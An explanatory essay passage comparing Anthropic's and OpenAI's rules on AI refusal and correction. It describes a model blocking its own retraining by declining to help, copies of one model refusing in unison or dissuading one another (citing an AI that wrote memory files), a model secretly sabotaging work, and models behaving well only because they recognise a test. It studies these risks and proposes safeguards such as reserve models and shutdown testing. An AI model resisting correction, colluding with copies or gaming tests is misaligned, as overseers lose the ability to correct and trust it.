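Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents differ most when a developer asks a model to help retrain itself. If Claude found the new training abhorrent, it could apparently decline to write the training examples, as long as it said it was declining and did not interfere when people wrote them instead. OpenAI's Spec requires GPT to cooperate with correction, so a GPT model that declined to write them would probably violate the Spec.

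Anthropic's answer is reasonable while people can do the work without the model. It becomes riskier as developers rely more on AI for their research, because a model that does most of that research could block its own correction by declining to help, without lying or sabotaging anything. A developer could guard against this by keeping a separate model, or enough skilled people, to retrain the first model without its help. OpenAI's answer avoids the problem but has the model actively help its authorised owners turn it into whatever they want, which is a serious drawback if they are planning something terrible.

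Then there is the possibility of many copies refusing at once. Suppose 1,000 soldiers receive the same order and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing. About 50 will refuse, and the rest can carry on. If 1,000 copies of one model replace them, and there is a 5% chance that the model judges the order to be wrong, then there is a 95% chance that none refuse and a 5% chance that they all do. (Real copies would vary somewhat, because a model doesn't always give the same answer.)

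If the order is part of a coup, unanimous refusal is excellent and unanimous obedience is a disaster, without even the 50 dissenters who might have warned the country. If the order is lawful and a faulty filter causes the refusal, an army could stop working in a moment. A trivial change in wording could conceivably have this effect, as changing the sequence of the options did with Claude Opus 5.5. Even if each copy declined openly, as the middle position allows, the public would still see a mutiny.

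A rule for single models therefore has to cover groups too. Copies should not dissuade or prevent one another from doing a task, as the AI that wrote the memory files tried to do. Anyone who depends on thousands of copies of one model also needs a different model or human staff in reserve.

### Whether the public could see the difference

Most people today would struggle to tell an AI that declines an order from one that resists it. Headlines use "refused" for both, and users see only the model's message, which it could send while secretly sabotaging the work.

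After a serious refusal, it would help if the company reported whether the system said it was declining, left people free to do the task another way, and stopped when someone with authority told it to. A reporter could then write, for example, that a hospital's AI declined to continue and staff switched it off without difficulty. That story would be less dramatic than one about a revolt, but it would tell frightened readers whether people could still stop the system, which they are likely to ask.

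Developers could also test refusal and acceptance of shutdown together by giving a model an order it is likely to decline, waiting for the refusal, and then trying to shut it down or replace it. Publishing how often the model did each would let people see that a model can refuse often and still accept shutdown. If a model never interfered in 1,000 attempts, its true rate of interference could still be as high as about 0.3%, by the usual statistical rule of thumb. It might also behave well only because it recognised the test. In its revised Spec, OpenAI tries to address this by telling GPT to treat the side effects of its actions as real even when a task looks like a simulation, so that tests give a truer picture of its behaviour.

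Publishing the rules in advance may be the best way to keep a refusal from looking like a revolt. In another version of the story about the president, Forethought imagines that both parties helped write rules on when the AI would assist a military deployment, and that the public had seen them tested. The AI helps with the operation, and there is no controversy. If the rules had required it to decline, the president might still have been furious, but he would have found it harder to claim that the AI had turned against him.
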